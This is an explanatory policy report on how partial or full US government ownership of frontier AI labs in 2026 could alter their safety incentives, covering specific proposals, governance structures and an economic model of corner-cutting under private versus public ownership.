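# How partial state ownership would change frontier AI developers' safety incentives

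## What a government stake is and which lab decisions it could affect

A government stake is a state's holding of shares, or of special rights attached to shares, in a company that also has private owners. Governments have held such stakes in banks, carmakers, airlines and oil producers. In 2026, US politicians began discussing stakes in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, and President Trump was also considering public stakes. OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about handing over a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

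OpenAI presents its offer as a way to give the public a share of the profits from AI. A stake could also change a lab's safety incentives, meaning what the lab gains or loses by spending on safety, delaying a release or reporting a danger. How much it changes them depends first on what the state gets with its shares.

### Money and votes

An ordinary share carries cash-flow rights, which are a claim on dividends and on the value of the shares, and control rights, which are the power to vote, appoint directors or veto decisions. In most companies, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes, but frontier labs have separated the two kinds of rights to an unusual degree.

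Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Class T elects a majority of the board but carries no economic rights. Class F is a single share held by a company that the co-founders own. It has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. Class E, for employees, has votes on only a few matters. Class N, held mostly by business partners, has full economic rights but no votes. Only Class A, the class offered to the public, has both full economic rights and votes.

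A government that acquired half of Anthropic's Class A shares would have at most about a quarter of the general votes (half of 49.9%) and no say in choosing the board's majority, unless the law that created the stake also rewrote the company's charter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions (Fortune, 2026). A 5% shareholder would get a director only if the foundation agreed. The same article quotes a scholar who doubts that these arrangements constrain OpenAI's leaders any more than those in place in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. A state's formal control rights, like a foundation's, might not give it actual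 control in a crisis.

The percentage in a headline therefore reveals little until one knows the form of the stake.

| Form | Claim on the money | Power over the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive minority holding | In proportion to the shares | None, or none in use |
| Voting minority | In proportion to the shares | Votes and perhaps a board seat, but a united majority can outvote it |
| Half or more, with board seats | Half or more | Can appoint directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive |
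| Golden share | Almost none | A veto over named decisions, such as moving the headquarters or selling the company |
| Holding through a separate fund | In proportion to the shares | Whatever the fund's mandate allows its managers to do |

The United States has used several of these. In the 1980 rescue of Chrysler, the government took warrants, which are rights to buy stock later, and sold them at a profit in 1983 without ever owning the company. In 1984 the federal deposit insurer took a majority of Continental Illinois, then one of the largest American banks. Both cases come from Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, which describes federal stakes as typically temporary and part of a bailout. Federal stakes no longer fit that pattern. A conversation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* put the number of recent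 federal equity deals at about 30, including one for 10% of Intel. In 2025 the government also took a golden share in US Steel.

Altman seems to favour a separate fund. Axios reported his interest in some sort of public wealth fund, and mentioned government-backed savings accounts as another possible way to hold the shares. The appeal for safety policy is that the people who manage the shares would not be the people who regulate the lab. Whether the two roles stay separate depends on who appoints the managers and who can dismiss them.

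### Why a lab may spend too little on safety

A government stake can improve a lab's incentives only if they are already flawed. The usual argument that they are starts from externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside the company and so do not enter its accounts. Anthropic made this argument about itself in 2023 when it explained its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It wrote that AI may create "unprecedentedly large externalities", and that the larger they are, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to serve the general public.

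Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can lose only what they invested and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, warned that the costs of a frontier AI accident might exceed the developer's ability to compensate victims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

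A little algebra shows how the two causes combine. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by Δ*p*. If the catastrophe would do harm *H*, society gains from the precaution whenever *c* is less than Δ*p* × *H*. The lab's owners face a smaller sum. They lose only *L*, the part of the harm that courts and departing customers charge to the company, and they cannot lose more than *W*, the company's whole worth. If they care only about money, they pay for the precaution when

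*c* < Δ*p* × min(*L*, *W*).

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in a 2026 funding round. In this example, whose other figures are invented, a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a precaution would reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the shareholders, who can't lose more than the company's value. They would turn it down if it cost $5 billion.

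Buying shares does not by itself change *L* or *W*. If the Treasury acquires half the stock, it simply takes half the gains and losses. The state already had good reason to care about *H* before it owned anything. Owning shares gives it an additional reason to care about *W* and may give it some power to act. Whether that helps depends on how the state uses the power and how strongly its new financial interest in *W* conflicts with its existing public interest in *H*.

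Competition also weakens labs' safety incentives. If a lab delays a model and its rivals do not, the lab loses customers and the public may gain little, because a comparable model comes out anyway. *Certified Safe (2024)*, a proposal for licensing frontier models, called the result "safety skimping". The clearest recent case is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' capabilities. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version, citing a "collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

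In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the signatories explicitly acknowledged that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back.

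Such statements are somewhat less credible because a company that intends to keep going has an obvious interest in saying it has no choice. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see the talk of a pause as business strategy. The February policy change is better evidence, because a lab gave up a burdensome promise and named its rivals as the reason.

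Commercial incentives can also favor safety. In April 2026, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected industry partners instead of releasing it to the public. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that this approach "plays really well" with corporate security chiefs, who buy AI products. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors may mark down Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh the public's interest against theirs. Labs are likely to fall furthest short on safety where a precaution is expensive and customers cannot see it.

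### Four outcomes and the decisions behind them

Risk-taking is the most direct outcome that a government stake might change. The typical decision is whether to hold back a finished model that fails a safety test or turns out to be dangerous. For example, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. A shareholder who wants revenue this year would give different advice on such a release than one who fears a wave of cyberattacks.

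Disclosure concerns what a lab tells outsiders about its dangers, for example whether it declares that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for its new safety policy was that the old one discouraged such declarations, since crossing a threshold would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. The problem is worse for models that are never released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that labs have growing reasons to keep their best systems for internal use, where they speed up the lab's own research and rivals learn nothing about them. Many of the resulting dangers, they add, would remain if governments partly nationalised the labs. A state with a board seat might well see test results that it does not see now, but this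 would not inform the public.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. It depends partly on choices that labs make. If an agency asks a lab to delay a release for further tests, for example, the lab can comply, or it can bypass the agency and appeal to the officials who hold the government's shares in it.

Finally, racing is competition that leads each lab to move faster than it would if it could count on the others to slow down too. A government stake could affect whether a lab pauses a training run before its rivals do. Lawfare quoted a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's October filing that it will not do so alone. A government with shares in only one lab would be in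 a quite different position on this decision from a government with shares in all of them.

### How a stake could reach those decisions

One route is instruction, in which the owner uses votes, directors or a veto to tell the company what to do. This requires control rights, which a state could use to make a lab hold back a dangerous model or drop safeguards that the state finds inconvenient. Nolan recounts that the US government and Anthropic fell out in February 2026 because the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government with a majority on the board could have settled that dispute through its directors.

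A second route runs through what the company expects from the state, and it needs no votes. Managers who believe that a part-owner will rescue the company, steer contracts to it or forgive its lapses will take more risk, whether or not they are right. Economists call the expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint. In the algebra above, it reduces the loss that shareholders fear, so even fewer precautions seem worthwhile. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that labs may want this kind of insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability. Profitability is not a pressing concern for Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading of the accounts, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing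 power, which makes a future rescue easier to imagine.

Third, a stake could change what the state wants when it regulates. Axios pointed out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If it held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a restriction that cut the share price by a tenth would lead to a paper loss of $5 billion. That is small relative to a federal budget of several trillion dollars, but it might matter more to an official who has to report the fund's returns, or to a president who has boasted about them.

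The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, worries that a president may pressure a company the government partly owns, a procurement office may favour it, and a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower its value. Cato presents these as possibilities. A government that owns no shares can still pressure a lab, buy from it and regulate it leniently, so the relevant question is how much a stake adds to these risks.

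A government stake can affect a lab's decisions through the state's power to give instructions or through its financial interest, depending on the form of the stake. A golden share lets the state instruct the lab but gives it almost no money to protect. With a passive 5% stake, the state can't order a delay but has a financial reason to dislike one. For safety purposes, these are almost different policies, though both are called public ownership.

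### Why the evidence is indirect

No large government stake in a frontier lab has been observed for long enough to measure its effects, so the available evidence is indirect. Economic theory can show what follows if owners and managers have certain goals, but it cannot establish that they have them. Studies of many firms can report average differences in risk-taking or disclosure between companies with and without state owners, but they mostly cover ordinary industries. Governments also do not choose companies at random. A state that buys into failing firms, for example, will own risky firms even if its ownership did not make them risky. Enforcement records can show whether regulators treat publicly owned organisations more gently, but only if lenient enforcement can be distinguished from good behaviour by those organisations.

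Histories of single companies show more about how decisions were made, including who knew of a danger and who overruled whom. But people write them after disasters, so they leave out the disasters that companies prevented. Golden shares and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) legally resemble what politicians have proposed for AI, but few have been involved in a decision about a dangerous product.

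A more basic objection is that evidence from other industries may not apply to AI at all. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, argues that a government faces little conflict when it owns banks, car companies or oil wells, because it wants them healthy both as their regulator and as their shareholder. In frontier AI, on this view, the two roles conflict, since good regulation may mean stopping the company from selling its best product. The contrast seems too strong. Safety rules also cost the owner of an oil field money, and a bank regulator often has to forbid a profitable loan. The most relevant cases for AI are those in which safety and profit conflicted under a state owner. The objection has more force against evidence about solvency, growth or efficiency.

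The remaining source of evidence is what governments have already done to AI labs without owning them. These cases involve the same industry, companies and decade, so they are the natural baseline for judging what ownership would add. However, they cannot show how a government would behave once it shared in a lab's losses.

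## The 2026 proposals for US government stakes in AI labs

Politicians and AI companies proposed several government stakes in 2026, but only Senator Sanders's has been drafted as a bill. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18. It would give the federal government half of the shares in every large AI company, with voting rights. OpenAI's 5% offer and President Trump's "partnership" are smaller and much vaguer, and neither has a stated connection with safety. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further than Sanders, calling for the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic entirely if they fail in the market.

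### How the Sanders bill would work

The bill imposes a one-time tax that companies must pay in newly issued stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%, and the company would receive no money for the new shares.

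The tax applies again whenever a company issues new shares, including shares it pays to employees. A lab that sold ten new shares to raise money for chips would have to give ten more to the government. This would make selling stock a much more expensive way for existing owners to finance growth, which might slow a lab down whatever the government's directors did.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, which the bill defines to include data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the breadth of this definition first among the bill's practical problems. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, so Google could not keep its AI and advertising businesses under one owner. In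 its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated that the government's half would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in all. OpenAI and Anthropic account for less than $2 trillion of that, so most of the fund's money would be in other companies.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury, would manage the shares and cast the votes. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of both houses of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own AI stock or take a job with an AI company for five years after leaving.

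According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one commissioner would represent "AI safety expertise", but the bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so a sales executive who left a lab more than two years ago might qualify. Another seat is for a representative of "public safety or national security interests", and could easily go to a former defence official who wants the military to have the strongest models soon. Neither requirement guarantees that any commissioner can judge a safety test.

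The commission must promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill neither defines nor ranks them. If a long delay to a model protected the public but threatened a lab's solvency, the commissioners would have to settle the conflict themselves.

American Action Forum reads the bill as requiring the government's directors to pursue these goals even against the company's financial interest, which is right in substance. In the Senate bill, one clause requires the directors to advance the goals, and another makes this a proper purpose under company law "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company" and shields the directors from liability for it. The second clause also protects decisions of the whole board that advance the goals, so directors elected by private shareholders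 could probably vote for a costly delay without fear of a lawsuit. This protection may be the most useful part of the bill for safety, and Congress could give it to every lab's directors without taking any shares.

### What half the votes would buy

Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership, but the bill would give the government both by taking half of each class of stock, regardless of the charter's rules on issuing new shares. The government would receive as many Class T shares, which elect the majority of the board, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds, so neither could outvote the other.

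The senator's office expects the commission to use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholder votes. But shareholders do not usually vote on model releases, and a lab's managers may not need the board's approval for them either. If the managers already had authority to release a model, an evenly split board could not stop them. The government would have a veto over dangerous releases only if its directors won a rule requiring the board's consent for them, or if Congress wrote such a rule into the bill.

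The bill adds less to public disclosure than it appears to. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company. But the bill bars commissioners from serving on those boards, so as drafted the annual report might cover no one. The report could also omit material non-public information, which would often include a failed safety test on an unreleased model. The government's directors might learn of such a test long before anyone outside the company did.

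The commission also may not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This ban does not apply to the individual directors. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce it when all the government's directors have the same goals. The ban could also hinder safety, since votes for a simultaneous pause at two labs might count as coordination.

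### A dividend that depends on share prices

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders's office calculates that at current valuations this would allow a payment of more than $1,000 per person. This is consistent with a $7 trillion fund, since 5% is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of about 340 million people.

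The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because half would go to private shareholders. The fund's half of a $1 trillion Anthropic would have to yield $25 billion a year, far more than the company's recent cash flow. The commission could sell shares voluntarily and lose votes, or press the labs for more revenue.

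The payout also gives the public a reason to dislike safety measures that lower share prices, though how strong a reason depends heavily on the measure. If the commission made a lab worth $1 trillion delay a model, and the lab's shares fell by a tenth for a year, the fund would lose $50 billion on paper. The annual payout would shrink by $2.5 billion, or about $7 per person, which few voters would notice. The effect would be smaller still if the shares recovered after two months, because the bill averages the fund's value over the months of the year.

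If the government slowed down the whole industry and all the fund's holdings lost a tenth of their value, the payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. A politician who defended the slowdown would have to explain a smaller cheque to every household. The payout would therefore make a general slowdown harder, which labs say they can't undertake alone, though it would hardly interfere with delaying a single dangerous model. Recipients would also suffer from an AI catastrophe, so they may well accept losing $100 to avoid one. But they would see the smaller payout every year without seeing any catastrophe that the slowdown had prevented.

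The bill bars money in the fund from going to an AI company that is insolvent or about to fail. This removes one source of a soft budget constraint but not the others. Congress could still rescue a lab with ordinary public money, and would have more reason to if the public owned half the lab's shares. Sanders's office maintains that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Its half would lose as much value as the other half, and the payments would fall too.

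### OpenAI's fund and its 5% offer

OpenAI proposed a public fund two months before Sanders introduced his bill. Its April 2026 paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces as "intentionally early and exploratory", suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to the paragraph quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and would distribute the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and companies would work out together how the fund acquires its first assets. The paragraph does not mention votes or directors, and the paper treats safety separately, as a task for new institutions and technical safeguards.

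Gardels quotes Altman's earlier and more specific idea of taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund sold nothing, it would own nearly 5% of each company after two years and about 22% after ten. The 5% that OpenAI has since proposed is modest by comparison. At the company's $852 billion valuation, it would be worth about $42.6 billion, a one-time amount of roughly $125 per American.

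OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*, which added that the parties had not agreed on final terms. Altman wants other leading labs to give 5% as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. In June, he met Senator Sanders for nearly an hour and told him that he supported public equity in AI companies but could not accept 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

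Nobody has published the rights that would come with OpenAI's shares. Even if the shares carried votes, a 5% holding could not override the foundation that appoints the directors, so the offer would do little to help officials stop a dangerous release. The offer also came while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios quoted an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw it as a "political move" to win favour with the administration. That suspicion is hard to confirm, but the timing makes it reasonable. Altman would presumably respond that he wants to keep ownership and rule-making separate. In the same week, he proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI.

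### What Trump and Anthropic have said

Trump describes a stake as a way to share money and make AI more popular. On June 5 he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", Cappelletti and Kim reported. According to Ma, he added that people would like AI better if they benefited from its success. He made a similar case later in June, from which Hale (2026) took the headline *'It would make 'em rich'*. The discussions centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily, and the returns would perhaps go to households as dividends. By July the White House had released no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

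A small voluntary stake could still be worth a lot. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gave the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, and pointed out that the government would then gain financially from helping the labs grow. Axios thought this would fit Trump's existing light-touch AI policy. If so, a stake would reinforce what his administration already wanted to do, and it would be hard to tell afterwards how much the stake had affected policy.

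Trump claimed to have spoken to all the companies, but Anthropic said it was not in talks about a stake. Its published position on public ownership is also more hesitant than the Sanders bill suggests. The bill's findings list Anthropic among the industry leaders who support a sovereign wealth fund so that AI "is developed safely". The source is Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which lists such funds among ideas for scenarios with dramatic job losses. The company wrote that these ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. It mentioned that government investment could shape the industry's behaviour, but the funds' main purpose was to spread the wealth.

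In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic would support letting existing government-backed savings accounts, which can now hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies if unemployment reached about 5%. It would consider sovereign wealth funds only if unemployment rose to unprecedented levels, and says it is less certain about the right answers in that case. For safety, it instead proposes giving the government legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, which would let the government stop a release without owning any of the company.

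### Taking over labs that fail

Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, who is not the senator, objected to a 50% stake before the bill appeared. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) shares the senator's goals but argues that owning shares would give the government reasons to remove regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They preferred to raise money through taxes and to influence the industry through a public AI model that private companies would have to match. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that they admit does not seriously compete with the leading labs on performance. Competition from such a model might improve transparency, but it's hard to see how it would stop a frontier lab from releasing something dangerous.

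In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went much further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandoned them. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and public utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders expect scientific cooperation to replace competing training runs, and they present the plan as a return to the companies' original mission of developing AI safely.

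The two articles conflict less than they appear to. A government that owns half a company benefits from a high stock price, as private investors do. Full ownership removes that incentive, although the government may have other reasons to hurry, such as military competition. The August proposal also depends on a collapse that has not happened. Schneier and Sanders would give investors and executives no golden parachute, but they describe the labs as "too valuable to let die", a promise that could itself create a soft budget constraint.

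### The designs side by side

| Proposal | Government's share | Votes | Board seats | Mandate | Payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders bill | 50% of every class of stock | Half, cast by a commission | As many as its shares allow | Five goals, including public safety | Up to 5% of the fund's average value a year |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Share the gains from AI | Returns to citizens |
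| OpenAI's 5% offer | 5%, with other labs to match | Not public | Not public | Share the gains from AI | Not settled |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not settled | Not public | Not public | Share the gains and make AI more popular | Possibly dividends to households |
| Anthropic's savings accounts | No set share; individuals hold the accounts | Not specified | None proposed | Prepare households for job losses | Returns to account holders |
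| Nationalisation after market failure | 100% | All | Congressional oversight | Safe AI in the public interest | None; the public gets the service |

Public safety is an explicit aim of only the Sanders bill and the nationalisation plan. OpenAI and Anthropic address safety in their policy papers, but through regulation and new institutions, and Trump's stated case for a stake does not mention it. It would be unfair to fault a proposal designed as a savings account for failing to stop a dangerous release. It would also be a mistake to count a 5% donation as a safety policy because it shares a name with the bill that has a safety mandate.

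### The arguments for and against

Sanders gives two independent reasons for public ownership. One is that AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective work, so the public deserves a share of the proceeds. This would justify a payment even if AI were perfectly safe. The other is control, including "the ability to slow it down". Other supporters put more weight on democracy in general. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

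American Action Forum objects mainly that the bill would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders wants the power to do more or less that, so they disagree more about whether a slower pace is desirable than about what the bill would do. Both sides would have reason to worry about the think tank's other prediction, that labs would use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors and to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts.

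David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned of a "corporate-government fusion" and predicted, as Ma reported, that officials could use AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and enforce ideological conformity. His argument is strong against a design in which political appointees hold half the votes, because they could invoke a goal as broad as public safety to demand that a chatbot stop spreading some opinion. It is weak against a savings account or a stake without votes. This creates a trade-off, because the rights that would let a government stop a dangerous model are largely the ones Sacks doesn't want it to have.

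The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* describes the bill's tax as confiscation, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property and the bill offers none. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders may challenge the law in court. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, calls the comparison with foreign funds misleading, because Norway built its fund from oil revenues and Canada's pension fund invests contributions from workers and employers.

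The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November. It would then need the signature of a president who has talked about voluntary transfers, or enough votes to override his veto. Even a voluntary deal would probably require an act of Congress, according to Axios. Such a deal would largely avoid the dispute over compensation, but a company that volunteers its shares can also refuse to include voting rights.

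## What theory says about ownership versus rules

A government that could specify in advance everything it wanted from a lab would not need to own a stake in the lab, because a law or contract could bind it whoever held the shares. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, made this argument about prisons and electricity companies. He argued that ownership matters because nobody can foresee and write down everything that will matter, so real contracts are incomplete. The owner decides what happens in situations the contract does not cover, a power economists call residual control rights.

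Rules for AI have large gaps of this kind. A regulator can require a lab to test whether each model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it can hardly list every future danger or define how hard the testers must try. A lab in a hurry could finish the required tests in two days instead of two weeks without breaking the rule. The theoretical case for public ownership rests on decisions like how long to test.

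### A model of cutting corners

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) set out the standard model of the choice between ownership and contracts. A government that wants a service, such as a prison, can either own the facility and employ a manager or sign a contract with a manager who owns the facility. The comparison extends to regulation because, as the paper notes in a footnote, one can interpret any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract.

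The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs. This saves *c*(*e*) but lowers the quality of the service by *b*(*e*), both measured in money. (In the earlier algebra about precautions, *c* was a cost; here it is a saving.) The effort costs the manager *e*. The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts. The government can see the damage but can't prove it in court, so it couldn't enforce a clause that fined the manager for it.

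Society as a whole gains *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) − *e*. Let *c*′ be the extra saving from one more small unit of effort, and *b*′ the extra damage. The best level of effort satisfies

*c*′ − *b*′ = 1.

At that point the last unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's permission. The owner keeps the savings and bears none of the damage, so it continues cutting until *c*′ = 1. This condition omits *b*′, so the owner cuts too much.

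A public manager needs the government's permission, since the government holds the residual control rights. The two of them bargain over the net gain, *c* − *b*, and the model assumes that they split it equally. If the government can't carry out the idea without the manager's participation, the manager chooses the effort at which

½(*c*′ − *b*′) = 1.

The manager now takes the damage into account but receives only half of the net gain, and therefore cuts costs too little. A manager whom the government could easily replace would receive less than half and make even less effort.

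### A numerical example

Suppose *e* is a lab's effort to ship a model sooner, and *c*(*e*) = 4√*e* is the commercial gain from that effort. The effort reduces safety by *b*(*e*) = *ke*, where *k* is the safety lost per unit of effort. The numbers are illustrative.

With *k* = 1, the best choice satisfies 2/√*e* − 1 = 1, which gives *e* = 1. The private owner solves 2/√*e* = 1 and chooses *e* = 4. The public manager solves ½(2/√*e* − 1) = 1 and chooses *e* = 4/9. The table repeats the calculation for *k* = 0.1. Net value is the gain from speed minus both the lost safety and the effort.

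| *k* | Who decides | Effort | Gain from speed | Safety lost | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best possible choice | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | Private owner | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Public manager | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | Best possible choice | 3.31 | 7.27 | 0.33 | 3.64 |
| 0.1 | Private owner | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.1 | Public manager | 0.91 | 3.81 | 0.09 | 2.81 |

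When haste is dangerous (*k* = 1), the private lab earns a profit of 4 but does 4 worth of harm to everyone else, so society gains nothing. When haste is nearly harmless (*k* = 0.1), the private lab does almost as well as possible, while the public manager wastes more than a fifth of the available value by moving too slowly. In this example, public ownership is better when *k* exceeds about 0.41.

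A lab makes decisions with very different values of *k*. Rushing out a better spreadsheet assistant probably reduces safety only a little, while rushing out an AI system that can break into computer networks may reduce it a lot. Ownership covers all of a lab's decisions, but a government can write strict rules for the dangerous ones and leave the rest alone. The model doesn't capture this advantage of rules because it has only one kind of shortcut.

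Hart and colleagues had only thin evidence that private owners cut quality in this way. They cite a Tennessee comparison in which a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over 15 months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators played this down because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At a detention centre in New Jersey, the private operator saved money by hiring guards who had guarded warehouses, which the contract turned out to allow. The operator also broke the contract's training requirements. When a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police.

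The New Jersey case supports the theory only in part. The vague hiring terms were a gap in the contract, but the training requirements were clear and the immigration service failed to enforce them. Better enforcement could have fixed the training problem without a change of ownership.

### Safety research and very large harms

The example leaves out improvements in quality, which are the main argument for private ownership in the model. A manager can also put effort *i* into innovations that raise quality by *β*(*i*). At a lab, these might be better methods for testing AI systems or detecting deception. The best choice of *i* satisfies *β*′ = 1. A private owner has to persuade the government to pay for the improvement and gets half its value, so the owner chooses *i* where ½*β*′ = 1. A public manager gets the same half if irreplaceable, and less otherwise.

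This can cancel the advantage of public ownership. Suppose that *k* = 1 again, that a safety innovation worth 4√*i* is now also possible, and that the public manager is replaceable enough to receive only a quarter of any gain. Private ownership then yields 3.00 and public ownership 3.03, although the public manager was far ahead in the table.

In this model, however, the private owner innovates only because the government pays for better quality. Frontier labs earn most of their money from customers, who will pay for an AI that follows instructions reliably but have less reason to pay for a lower risk to strangers. Where nobody pays for an improvement, the private incentive to make it disappears. A government could restore that incentive without owning shares, by buying safety research or offering prizes.

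Shleifer, in *State versus Private Ownership*, concluded that state ownership is likely to be better only when cost-cutting can do serious damage that contracts can't prevent, innovation is fairly unimportant, competition is weak and suppliers care little about their reputation. His example is Air Force One, the president's plane. A frontier lab seems to meet the condition about damage and clearly fails the one about innovation. But Shleifer assumes innovation is desirable. People who want AI to advance more slowly would count some of the lost innovation as a benefit, at least if safety research didn't slow down as much.

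The effect of competition is harder to judge. In the 1997 model, private supply gives the best possible result if customers can assess quality and suppliers compete perfectly, because a supplier loses money when its quality falls. A company that buys an AI model can tell whether the model writes good code but can't easily tell whether it would help a terrorist, so competition protects only some kinds of quality.

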